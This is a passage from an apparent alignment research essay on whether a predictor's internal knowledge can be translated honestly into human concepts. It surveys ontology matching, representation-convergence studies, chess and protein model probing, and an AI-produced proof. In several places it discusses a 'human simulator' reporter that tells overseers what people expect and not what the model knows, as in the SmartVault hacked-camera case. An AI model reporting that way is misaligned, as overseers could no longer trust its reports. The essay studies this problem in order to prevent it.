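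His test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The search started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It sometimes got stuck on inferior solutions, but the best of ten runs matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle place about evenly between the old second and third. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as it should.

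This method requires maps that work in both directions, which avoids a problem with the one-way test in the Game of Life. A map that sends every state to the empty grid passes that test perfectly, but it would do badly here because nobody could recover the new model's predictions from an empty grid. However, the requirement to map back also penalises a correct translation if the AI's model is much more detailed than ours. For example, a person's description of a chair doesn't contain enough information to recover its atoms.

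The larger obstacle is the size of the tables. The corridor requires two tables of 20 probabilities. If each model had 100 yes-or-no variables, it would have 2^100 states, and a single table would need 2^200 entries, or about 1.6 × 10^60. De Blanc says the method is intractable for large ontologies and leaves open how to match models efficiently using their internal structure.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) met a similar difficulty in a later plan, which looks for an explanation of a model's behaviour and then checks whether a new case has the same explanation. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives some reasons for optimism about defining explanations and checking new cases against them, but no simple reason to think that finding specific enough explanations is tractable. It names this step as the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk.

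### Wrong interpretations that pass every check

Developers could instead search for a reporter that agrees with people on the questions they can check, but a flexible search could find a wrong translation. Suppose the vault's alarm is armed in every training video that contains the diamond, and off in the others. A reporter that answers questions about the diamond by reading the predictor's variable for the alarm will pass every check. It reads the predictor's real state rather than imitating anyone, but it translates the wrong variable as "diamond".

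More checks rule out more wrong reporters, but the number of checks required grows with the length of the correct one. If the correct reporter takes 10,000 bits to specify, the search has to allow for about 2^10,000 candidates. If each wrong candidate answered yes-or-no questions at random, about 2^9,000 of them would survive 1,000 checks, and it would take roughly 10,000 checks to bring the expected number down to one. This estimate is optimistic, because the alarm reporter and the human simulator are systematically right on the kind of question that people can check.

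Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a strong version of this objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They studied a standard test of whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers look for a map from the network's internal state to the algorithm's variables, change one variable through the map, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, every algorithm that solves a task passes this test on every network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions, mainly that each layer of the network preserves all the information about the input.

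This is an existence proof with extremely overfitted maps, so it doesn't show that training would find such a map. The experiments come closer to showing that. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. A language model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues trained maps for Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the maps still fitted the algorithm to them. On examples that weren't used to train the maps, the fit was perfect even for untrained models with random parameters.

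A random network preserves most of the information in its input, so a powerful map can compute the answer from the network's activations even though the network hasn't computed it. A powerful reporter could do the same with a predictor's state, so its correct answers would be weak evidence of what the predictor had computed.

Restricting the map removes this freedom. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, the algorithm did not fit the 410-million-parameter model closely until the model was fully trained. But a linear map can miss facts that a network stores nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Xu and colleagues leave the same choice open, because usable information depends on the chosen set of rules V.

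An eight-layer map fitted the 410-million-parameter model almost perfectly at every stage, even before training began, but maps with one or two layers fitted perfectly only later in training. A simple map that fits is therefore better evidence of a real match than a complicated one. Preferring simple maps could guide developers to the correct translation if it is simple, but would lead them away from it if it is long or slow.

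## Whether models' concepts converge with one another and with ours

A preference for simple translations helps developers only if the correct translation is simple, which is more likely if the predictor's concepts resemble ours. Nobody has measured this resemblance for a predictor like the SmartVault's. Researchers have instead compared trained networks with one another and with people, mostly on pictures and words for everyday things. The two comparisons are separate because networks could share concepts that people lack.

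### How to compare two networks

A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input. Researchers can't match two networks' lists entry by entry, because the lists may differ in length and the hundredth number in one doesn't correspond to the hundredth in the other. Instead, they treat each list as a point in space and compare how the two networks arrange the same inputs.

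Neighbour overlap is the simpler of the two main measures. For each input, it finds the *k* nearest other inputs in each network and calculates the share that appear in both sets. Suppose *k* is 3. A vision network places a photo of a diamond closest to photos of a ring, a glass and an ice cube, and a language network places the photo's caption closest to the captions for the ring, the glass and a gold bar. The overlap for the diamond is 2/3, and the networks' score is the average overlap over all inputs. With *n* inputs, two unrelated networks would score about *k*/(*n* − 1), which is about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

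Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of inputs, however far apart. Each network gives a table of similarities, with entries *A*ᵢⱼ for one network and *B*ᵢⱼ for the other. After subtracting the row and column averages, one computes

CKA = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ*B*ᵢⱼ / (√Σ *A*ᵢⱼ² × √Σ *B*ᵢⱼ²)

The result is 1 if one table is a positive multiple of the other. CKA is stricter than neighbour overlap in one respect. If a network stretched long distances more than short ones, every input would keep its neighbours, but CKA could fall.

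Neither score measures how hard translation is, and both can be low even when translation is very easy. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, studied a linear autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and reconstructs it using only weighted sums. They prove that all its best solutions on the same data differ by an invertible matrix, so a single matrix multiplication translates exactly between any two of them. Yet under idealised training from random starting points, two such solutions almost surely have a CKA below 1. In their experiments, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed closely on neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite sample size. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, made agreement reliable from about 4,000 samples upwards.

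A high score can also mislead. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two networks may agree on one set of inputs and differ on others. For example, two networks that agree on ordinary photographs may disagree on footage from a hacked camera.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data and for different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. In the analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and networks recover more of the reality behind them as they improve.

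Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those able to solve more visual tasks had more similar representations. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. But the scores reached only about 0.16, so fewer than two of an input's ten neighbours were the same. That is about sixteen times the chance level but far below a perfect 1. They leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

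They give three reasons to expect convergence. Each additional task rules out some representations, larger networks are more likely to reach the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also work out an idealised case, in which the world is a series of distinct events and each event has exactly one picture and one sentence. Some networks learn by distinguishing things that occur close together from things that don't. At their optimum, the similarity between *a* and *b* is, apart from a constant,

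log [P(*a* | *b*) / P(*a*)]

If *a* occurs in one situation in 1,000 overall, but in one in ten of those that contain *b*, the similarity is log 100. One-to-one correspondence makes these probabilities the same for pictures as for sentences, so both kinds of network learn the same similarities. To check this on real data, Huh and colleagues derived colour similarities from photographs and from text, and both sets roughly matched how people perceive colours.

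Real captions leave things out, and it's hard to see what picture would convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept that missing information limits convergence. They also restrict the argument to systems that perform many tasks, since a specialised system might do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

If the hypothesis holds, Huh and colleagues expect the function between two aligned representations to be simple and easy to obtain. A reporter should then have a short description and take little searching to find.

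### Calibration and the replies to it

Gröger, Wen and Brbić argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that much of the apparent convergence comes from the size of the networks. Unrelated networks get a higher CKA by chance when their lists of numbers are long relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 40-layer networks allow 1,600, so the best match tends to be higher between deeper networks, even if the networks are unrelated.

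Their correction shuffles the captions so that they no longer match their pictures, then repeats the procedure many times, including the search for the best layers. This gives a threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), where *s* is the original score, or zero if *s* is below τ. For example, a hypothetical original score of 0.40 and threshold of 0.25 would give a calibrated score of 0.20.

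Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, which rotates and rescales one set of points to fit the other, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were.

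This weaker kind of agreement would still help a reporter. A few labelled diamonds would mark out a region of the predictor's space where most other cases are diamonds too. Shared distances would help much more, because one rotation and rescaling could then match a whole vocabulary. Without them, a translator might need many local rules and therefore a longer description.

In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison mixed up two distinctions, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They added a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs into one network. The share of links common to two models' trees also rose with capability, and across the 204 pairs it had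 a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap.

You and colleagues then gave less weight to a shared link the more the two models disagreed about its length. A parameter sets how strict this is. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link keeps 91% of its weight at the loosest setting, 39% at the next and almost nothing at the one after. Average agreement fell to the following shares of its original level:

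| Strictness | Neighbours | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| Ten times stricter | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| A hundred times stricter | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline is inevitable because a stricter rule penalises the same mismatch more heavily. The rise in agreement with model size also flattened, which is more informative. You et al. conclude that models converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how closely they are related.

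Shi and colleagues replied in October that about 88% of the minimum spanning tree links shared by vision and language models joined an input to its nearest neighbour. Such a tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so the evidence for global structure is again mostly neighbour overlap.

They also found a problem with the calibration. The CKA that two networks would reach by chance varies between layers, and is highest in layers that spread the inputs over many directions. A search through shuffled data tends to settle on those layers, even if the real match is elsewhere. If their chance level rises faster with model size than the real match does, calibration takes more away from larger models. Shi and colleagues measured the correlation between CKA and model size within four families of language models:

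| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated correlation kept its original sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence "remains open".

LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each had only three model sizes, too few for a statistically significant trend. The results also depend on how the data are prepared. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme values before comparing networks. When Shi and colleagues skipped the clipping for BLOOMZ's middle layers, the correlation with model size went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues had treated the trend in neighbour overlap as the part of the evidence that held up, so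 its reversal makes any claim about convergence with scale less secure.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether vision and language models rank pairs of inputs by similarity in the same order and differ only in how they scale distance. Allowing any increasing function between the two sets of distances, instead of a straight line, explained only about 0.1% more of the discrepancy. The models therefore disagree about which pairs are more alike, and a translator couldn't fix that by rescaling the distances.

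### Broad categories and fine distinctions

A set of 1,024 pictures may contain only one car, so two networks can agree on its neighbours because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million pictures and captions, and the overlap among ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more cars to choose from, a vision model might pick one in the same pose, while a language model might pick a caption about the same make.

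Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to the measure, because the ten pictures nearest to a given one are much closer to it in a collection of 15 million than in one of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues found stable agreement when they let the number of neighbours grow with the collection. But even with a small, fixed number of neighbours, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections. Models of the same kind can evidently share fine distinctions, while the concepts that vision models share with language models are mostly broad categories.

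Longer captions closed some of the gap, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. Among 55 language models, recent ones with higher scores on science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic no longer matched the vision model more closely. The earlier trend partly continued on two older measures of text prediction and common sense.

A reporter for the SmartVault would have to translate a video model's variables into words, which is the harder of these comparisons. Agreement on broad categories might be enough to locate gemstones but not to tell a diamond from a good fake. The video model could still have a clear variable for that difference, because a neighbour score doesn't measure everything a translator could read out.

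### Agreement with people

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 vision models using 22,248 photographs of objects. They broke down each model's similarities between the photographs into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight, so one might be high for animals and another for a certain texture. A dimension's universality is how closely it matches its counterparts in the other models on average, corrected for chance. Universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54.

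People then looked at the photographs with the highest weights on 1,059 of these dimensions. They could find no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal. Most of the universal ones grouped things by meaning, such as food or household objects. Models with more universal dimensions also better predicted which of three pictures a person would call the odd one out, with a correlation of 0.76 across models.

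For these models, the shared concepts are largely the human ones, but the dimensions found in only one model contributed as much to that model's similarities as the shared dimensions did. A translator that covered only the shared dimensions might be short, but it would leave out a large part of what the model represents. Some of the unrecognisable dimensions may exist only because the method can't separate features in superposition.

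Universality had almost no correlation with a model's accuracy (−0.04) or its number of parameters (0.08), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that capability drives convergence. But further training to match human judgments of similarity raised universality in eight of the nine models that received it. Developers who have human judgments to train on can apparently make a model's concepts both more human-like and more widely shared among models.

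In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) looked for the features of language models' design and training that are associated with human-like concepts. They asked 77 openly available models 35,000 questions each about 128 everyday objects, of the form "which is more similar to a lion, a banjo or a car?" They used the answers to map each model's concepts and compared each map with one based on 4.7 million human judgments.

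Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a close match with people. Wider internal layers and longer context also predicted a closer match. Larger models matched people better (a correlation of 0.45), but size added nothing to the prediction once the other features were included. Training on images as well as text predicted a slightly worse match, though the sample included few such models.

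Studdiford and colleagues tracked the match through successive stages of training for a few model families. It improved when developers trained models on example answers and on preferences between answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, had a "more muted" effect. There were too few models for a firm conclusion, but the difference would matter if it held up, because this last kind of training rewards correct results whether or not the concepts behind them are human.

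This test is weak for our purposes because it uses the models' answers. A model could do well by predicting what people say about lions and banjos, as a human simulator does, whatever concepts it used elsewhere. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, avoided this problem by reading the models' internal states. They gave language models a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and recorded the representation from which each model would produce the word. Similarities between these representations in LLaMA3-70B, a model trained only on text, correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of word pairs. The similarities also matched people's choice of the odd one out in 52% of triplets, compared with 33% for guessing and 43% for FastText, a much simpler method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers.

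### Whether human-likeness falls as capability rises

Xu, Zhang and colleagues also found that models whose concepts were arranged more like LLaMA3-70B's tended to do better on a range of language and reasoning tasks, with a correlation of 0.83. Studdiford and colleagues found that, among the models they tested, more human-like models tended to score higher on most benchmarks. The correlation was strongest, at 0.74, on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

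The relationship between capability and human-likeness shows a few signs of weakening. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, yet several open models with far lower scores matched people better. This could be an early case of the predicted decline in legibility beyond human performance, but it is only one model, and we can't tell whether its human-likeness fell without results from earlier versions. FastText also matched people notably well despite its simplicity, so a close match doesn't require much capability.

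Comparisons with the brain show a similar levelling off. In most of them, researchers record brain activity while people read or listen, then fit a linear map that predicts the activity from a language model's internal state. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 such studies. Several found that larger models predict brain activity better. But when Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of size shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, already came close to the maximum match with brain activity, and that further gains in predicting text didn't improve the match.

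The effect of instruction tuning on brain alignment is also unclear. Aw and colleagues measured an average improvement of 6%, while Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit after controlling for model size. López-Cardona and colleagues still read the evidence as support for convergence, but it seems to fit a plateau in alignment better than a steady increase. A plateau wouldn't by itself make translation harder, because models can learn new concepts without losing the familiar ones.

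### Convergence from the world or from human data

Nearly all of these models learned from text or photographs made by people, so their agreement might reflect the shared data more than the world. Koepke and colleagues say that overlapping internet data would be expected to produce agreement on broad categories. Huh and colleagues concede that developers often aim for human-like systems, and that this aim could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

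*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared how four language models group concepts. Three reliably grouped concepts from the same topic, but only one, Mistral, reliably grouped synonyms worded to look different. If the models shared a deep grasp of meaning, we would expect them to group synonyms at least as reliably as concepts from the same topic. The results are consistent with the models having learned which words tend to occur together, although the paper leaves the question open.

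However, a model that learns which words occur together may also learn about the world. In Huh and colleagues' idealised case, the two are the same, because words occur together as often as the events they describe. Real text departs from this wherever people choose what to mention. A better test would compare networks trained on text and photographs with networks trained on data that nobody had selected for human interest. Mahner and colleagues name images with little human relevance as an important next step.

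Their study includes some evidence from outside human culture. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in the visual cortex of two macaques (a correlation of 0.74). Macaques don't learn from captions, so the shared dimensions are less likely to be only a product of human labels. But macaques have visual systems much like ours, and these two were looking at objects that people had chosen. Training on a narrower range of images reduced universality. A network trained only on faces scored 0.056, about half the score of similar networks trained on varied objects.

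Training on human data also helps both kinds of reporter. It gives the predictor human concepts, which a direct translator can use, and teaches it how people describe things, which a human simulator can use. Training a model on a lot of human text could therefore make honest translation easy without making it easier than imitating a human.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a problem that would remain even if two networks agreed perfectly. Suppose an internal state responds to dogs, but also to a horse in poor light. Its correlations alone don't determine whether it represents "dog" or "dog, or horse in poor light", and a second network that makes the same mistakes will agree with the first. They recommend looking at what the rest of the system uses the state for. In the vault, two video models could agree on a variable for "diamond" that really tracks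 whether the footage shows one, so their agreement wouldn't warn the owners that the camera had been hacked.

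## What happens where models know more than people

The worry about translation concerns systems that know more than people do, and a few narrow ones already exist. Chess programs beat the best human players, protein models find previously undescribed patterns in protein sequences, and in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

### Human concepts in a self-taught chess player

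AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, plays chess far better than any person. Its neural network estimates who will win from a given position and which moves are promising, and a search procedure uses these estimates to explore how the game could continue. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without using human games, so it can't have copied its concepts from human players.

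In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in the network at many points during a million training steps. They took some concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine whose programmers wrote formulas for ideas such as king safety, and added 116 of their own. For each concept they fitted a probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in one of the network's 20 layers, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero.

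The probes recovered little early in training, but for many concepts their accuracy began to climb quickly at around 32,000 steps. In a longer 2021 version of the paper, a probe on the tenth layer explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score from 64,000 steps onwards. The values AlphaZero placed on the pieces, relative to a pawn, also settled close to those human players use.

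These translators take little computation or human labour. A layer contains 16,384 numbers, so a probe needs at most that many weights and one constant, and it runs almost instantly. Fitting a probe took between 50,000 and 100,000 labelled positions per concept, but a program supplied the labels. Translation is also easier in chess than it would be in the SmartVault, because AlphaZero receives the board as a list of pieces and squares, so its basic variables match ours from the start.

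Some concepts became harder to read as AlphaZero improved. Probes became better at recovering Stockfish's threat score during training, then became worse. After about 100,000 steps, Stockfish's measure of material, the combined value of each side's pieces, also became harder to recover from the later layers. This resembles the final decline in Olah's curve, but in well-trained networks probes could still recover threats fairly well from an early layer. A reporter that can read every layer would therefore lose much less of this information than one that reads only the last.

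McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses these quantities as intermediate steps, then discards them or stores them in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. AlphaZero may also evaluate positions differently from Stockfish, whose formula for threats combines facts about which pieces are under attack with its programmers' judgement of how much each attack matters. Probes did well on more factual questions, such as whether a player can capture the opposing queen.

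The probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's overall score also seem to reflect a real difference between the two systems. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe overrated White's position, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out half-finished exchanges because its search plays them out, but AlphaZero's network has to account for the next capture.

No one has measured how much of AlphaZero's knowledge human concepts cover. Probes for a few concepts, mostly about pawns, failed at every stage, perhaps because of the penalty on weights. When McGrath and colleagues split the network's activity into components without using human concepts, most components in later layers remained unexplained. All the test positions came from human games, so it is unclear how well the probes would work in the stranger positions AlphaZero reaches on its own.

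Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without search. Their probes detected six strategic concepts with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50–65% by the fifteenth of 18 layers. Guessing would give about 50%. They conclude that AI systems become more alien as they get better at a task. The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because it compares layers within one network rather than weaker networks with stronger ones. A late layer may drop a concept because only the information that determines the move still has to be kept.

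Their other experiment is more relevant to honest reporting. They fitted probes on ordinary chess and tested them on Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Accuracy for knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away) fell from 84% to 72%. Translators fitted to familiar cases may therefore lose accuracy in unfamiliar ones. But this network also plays Chess960 much worse, so the concepts themselves may have been less clear.

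### Teaching grandmasters new concepts

Finding familiar concepts in AlphaZero doesn't reveal what else it knows. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They found the concepts in four steps:

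1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. The stronger version's choice was likely to depend on something it had learned late in training.
2. They compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with inferior ones that its search had considered. They then looked for a short list of weights, *v*, whose weighted sum of the network's activity was at least as high along the chosen continuation as along the others. Each *v* is a candidate concept.
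3. They tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and then faced new ones.
4. They tested for novelty by trying to rebuild *v* from patterns in the network's activity on human games, and then from patterns in its activity on AlphaZero's own games. They kept the concept if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction.

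The third step, which tested teachability, removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the fourth removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

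| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Their scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the sample is so small. They also point out that the solutions may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped rule this out. The experiment with the student network included such a comparison, and the network learned much more from positions that illustrated a concept than from random ones.

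One puzzle illustrates what the players had to learn. The grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first uses the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreats it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, which makes it worthwhile for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The sacrifice would lose if the pawn hadn't moved.

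Schut and colleagues used puzzles to teach the grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts without explaining them in words, which avoided having to develop a shared language with the machine. They admit that it isn't immediately clear what the examples of one of the concepts have in common. The grandmasters learned to apply some of AlphaZero's knowledge by extending their own world models, whereas a direct translator can only use the concepts people already have.

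### What the teachability filter hides

Schut and colleagues attribute the 97.6% to their rule for choosing the student, and they expected many of the candidates to be familiar ideas or to apply only to a single position. The figure combines these with any concepts that were too hard to learn, so it doesn't measure the share of AlphaZero's concepts that can't be taught.

The student is also a poor stand-in for a person. It was an earlier version of AlphaZero, so it already shared much of the final version's representation of positions. It might easily learn a concept that no person could, or fail to learn from examples a concept that a person would grasp from a good explanation. Teaching players a random sample of the rejected concepts would be the most informative follow-up. Even then, the method would miss any concept that doesn't correspond to a single weighted sum.

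In the nineteenth layer, positions from AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions, about 5% more than the 7,857 for positions from human games. Schut and colleagues treat the number of directions as a rough proxy for the number of concepts, so that difference hints at how much AlphaZero's games contain that human games don't. The 5% isn't the share of concepts that are new, because AlphaZero's games could also lack some of the directions found in human games.

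Even if most of AlphaZero's concepts turned out to be unteachable, people could still get useful answers from it. AlphaZero estimates who will win, and any player can understand and use that estimate without understanding the reasons behind it. It can make these estimates because every game in its training ended with a known result, but the SmartVault's owners have no record of what really happened in the cases that fool them.

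### Protein features with and without a human name

Protein language models learn from chains of amino acids much as ordinary language models learn from text. ESM-2, for example, learned by predicting the roughly 15% of amino acids that its developers had hidden in each chain. It trained only on sequences, as *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) points out, so it never saw biologists' descriptions of what a protein does.

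Researchers often train a sparse autoencoder to find out what such a model has learned. This second network re-expresses the model's activity as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers then compare the features with Swiss-Prot, a database in which biologists have annotated proteins with details such as where other molecules bind.

*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares two sizes of ESM-2. At best, features from the 8-million-parameter model matched 95 of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts (20%), while features from the 3-billion-parameter model matched 233 (49%). Over this range, the larger model had more human concepts in readable form, the opposite of what we would expect if models' concepts drifted away from ours as the models grew.

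Most of the features still had no match. The autoencoder for the larger model had 20,480 features and produced at most 2,677 matches between a feature and a concept. One feature can match several concepts, so at most about 13% of the features matched anything. *RumiFold* (2026) used a much longer list of 9,276 annotations. It found matches for 21.3% of the features of ESM-C, another protein model, and for 13.7% of the features of RumiFold, a language model that takes ESM-C's representations as input and learns to predict how proteins fold.

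These matches are unlikely to be accidents. Only 1.1% of the features in an untrained version of RumiFold's autoencoder had matches. In *InterPLM* (2024), an earlier study of ESM-2, models with random parameters had hundreds of features for individual amino acids but none that matched a biological concept.

A feature without a match may still represent a concept people already have. The database is incomplete, and *RumiFold* counts a missing annotation as a failure to match, so its percentages are lower bounds. A feature can also be more specific than any annotation. *InterPLM* examined one cluster of features that had no Swiss-Prot label and identified it as marking glycosyltransferases, a family of enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Other unmatched features may be artefacts of the autoencoder, and some may correspond to undiscovered biology. No one has worked out how many fall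 into each group.

For an honest reporter, the share of human concepts that have a matching feature (49%) matters more than the share of features that have a human name (13%). For example, a biologist who asks where a protein binds to a drug needs only a readable feature for binding sites.

Automated labelling produces a much higher total. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5 described all 16,384 features of an autoencoder for ESM-C, labelling 2,984 as binding sites and 1,189 as relating to catalysis. It is therefore now practical to describe every feature, but the descriptions may not all be correct. GPT-5 learned biology from human writing, so it is likely to describe an unfamiliar feature in familiar terms even if they fit badly.

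Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, has a feature that its developers linked to prophages, which are viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested that feature on many genomes. The feature picked out the prophages cleanly in some, but in others it was noisy or responded to unrelated DNA. It scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while a neural network classifier built on Evo 2 scored 0.680. Overall, the single feature detected prophages almost as well as the classifier, but its label was misleading in some of the genomes.

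### Proofs that nobody has read

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed a day later that the proof was correct.

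Mathematicians know that the theorem is true but can't yet explain why. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that nobody has read the whole proof, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true." In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026), another mathematician, compares the event to Move 37, a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts.

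In one sense this knowledge is already fully translated. Every line of a Lean proof rests on definitions and axioms that people wrote, so every variable in it has a human counterpart. The obstacle is the effort it takes to read. A written version would run to about 60,000 pages (Alpöge first said more than 250,000, then called that a joke). At an assumed pace of 20 pages a day, reading it would take more than eight years.

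The proof's length is weak evidence that Claude's ideas are alien. Alpöge decided he couldn't produce anything readable and made no effort to keep the proof short. He expects most of it to turn out to be unnecessary. A readable version might rely on familiar ideas combined in an unexpected way, or on a few new ones that mathematicians could learn.

Claude, unlike AlphaZero, learned from human writing, including mathematics. Even so, its Lean proof doesn't record how Claude found the argument. The code could omit the analogies and failed attempts that led there, as published human proofs usually do. Checking the code confirms the result but reveals nothing about the model's internal concepts.

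People can also check such proofs without understanding them. When OpenAI released a large collection of AI-generated mathematics in October 2026, McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs and confirmed that they were internally consistent, but he says he understood none of them. Such checking is an alternative to translation when a question has a formal statement and a proof that a computer can check. People then need to verify only that the statement means what they think it does. The question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" has no such proof, so the SmartVault's owners would still depend on the reporter.

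Mathematicians disagree about how much the missing explanation matters. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight they can share, and that the AI results have not done so. In a lecture that McBurnett discusses, Terence Tao accepts that machines will produce proofs and wants mathematicians to put more of their effort into "proof digestion", which means explaining, checking and simplifying them. Nobody knows how much digestion the Riemann proof will need or how many new concepts it contains.

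## What translation has cost in language models

Researchers have put more effort into interpreting language models than into interpreting chess programs or protein models, and they have published enough figures to compare what different tools require. All of these tools start from a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for every token (a word or part of a word). Some tools need enormously more computation than others, and none yet gives answers that people can accept without checking.

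### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers used the two older tools, linear probes and sparse autoencoders, on AlphaZero and the protein models. A linear probe requires most of the human work at the start, when researchers choose a concept and label examples, while a sparse autoencoder requires most of it afterwards, when they work out what each feature means.

A larger autoencoder captures more of the activations, with diminishing returns. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares three sizes for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019:

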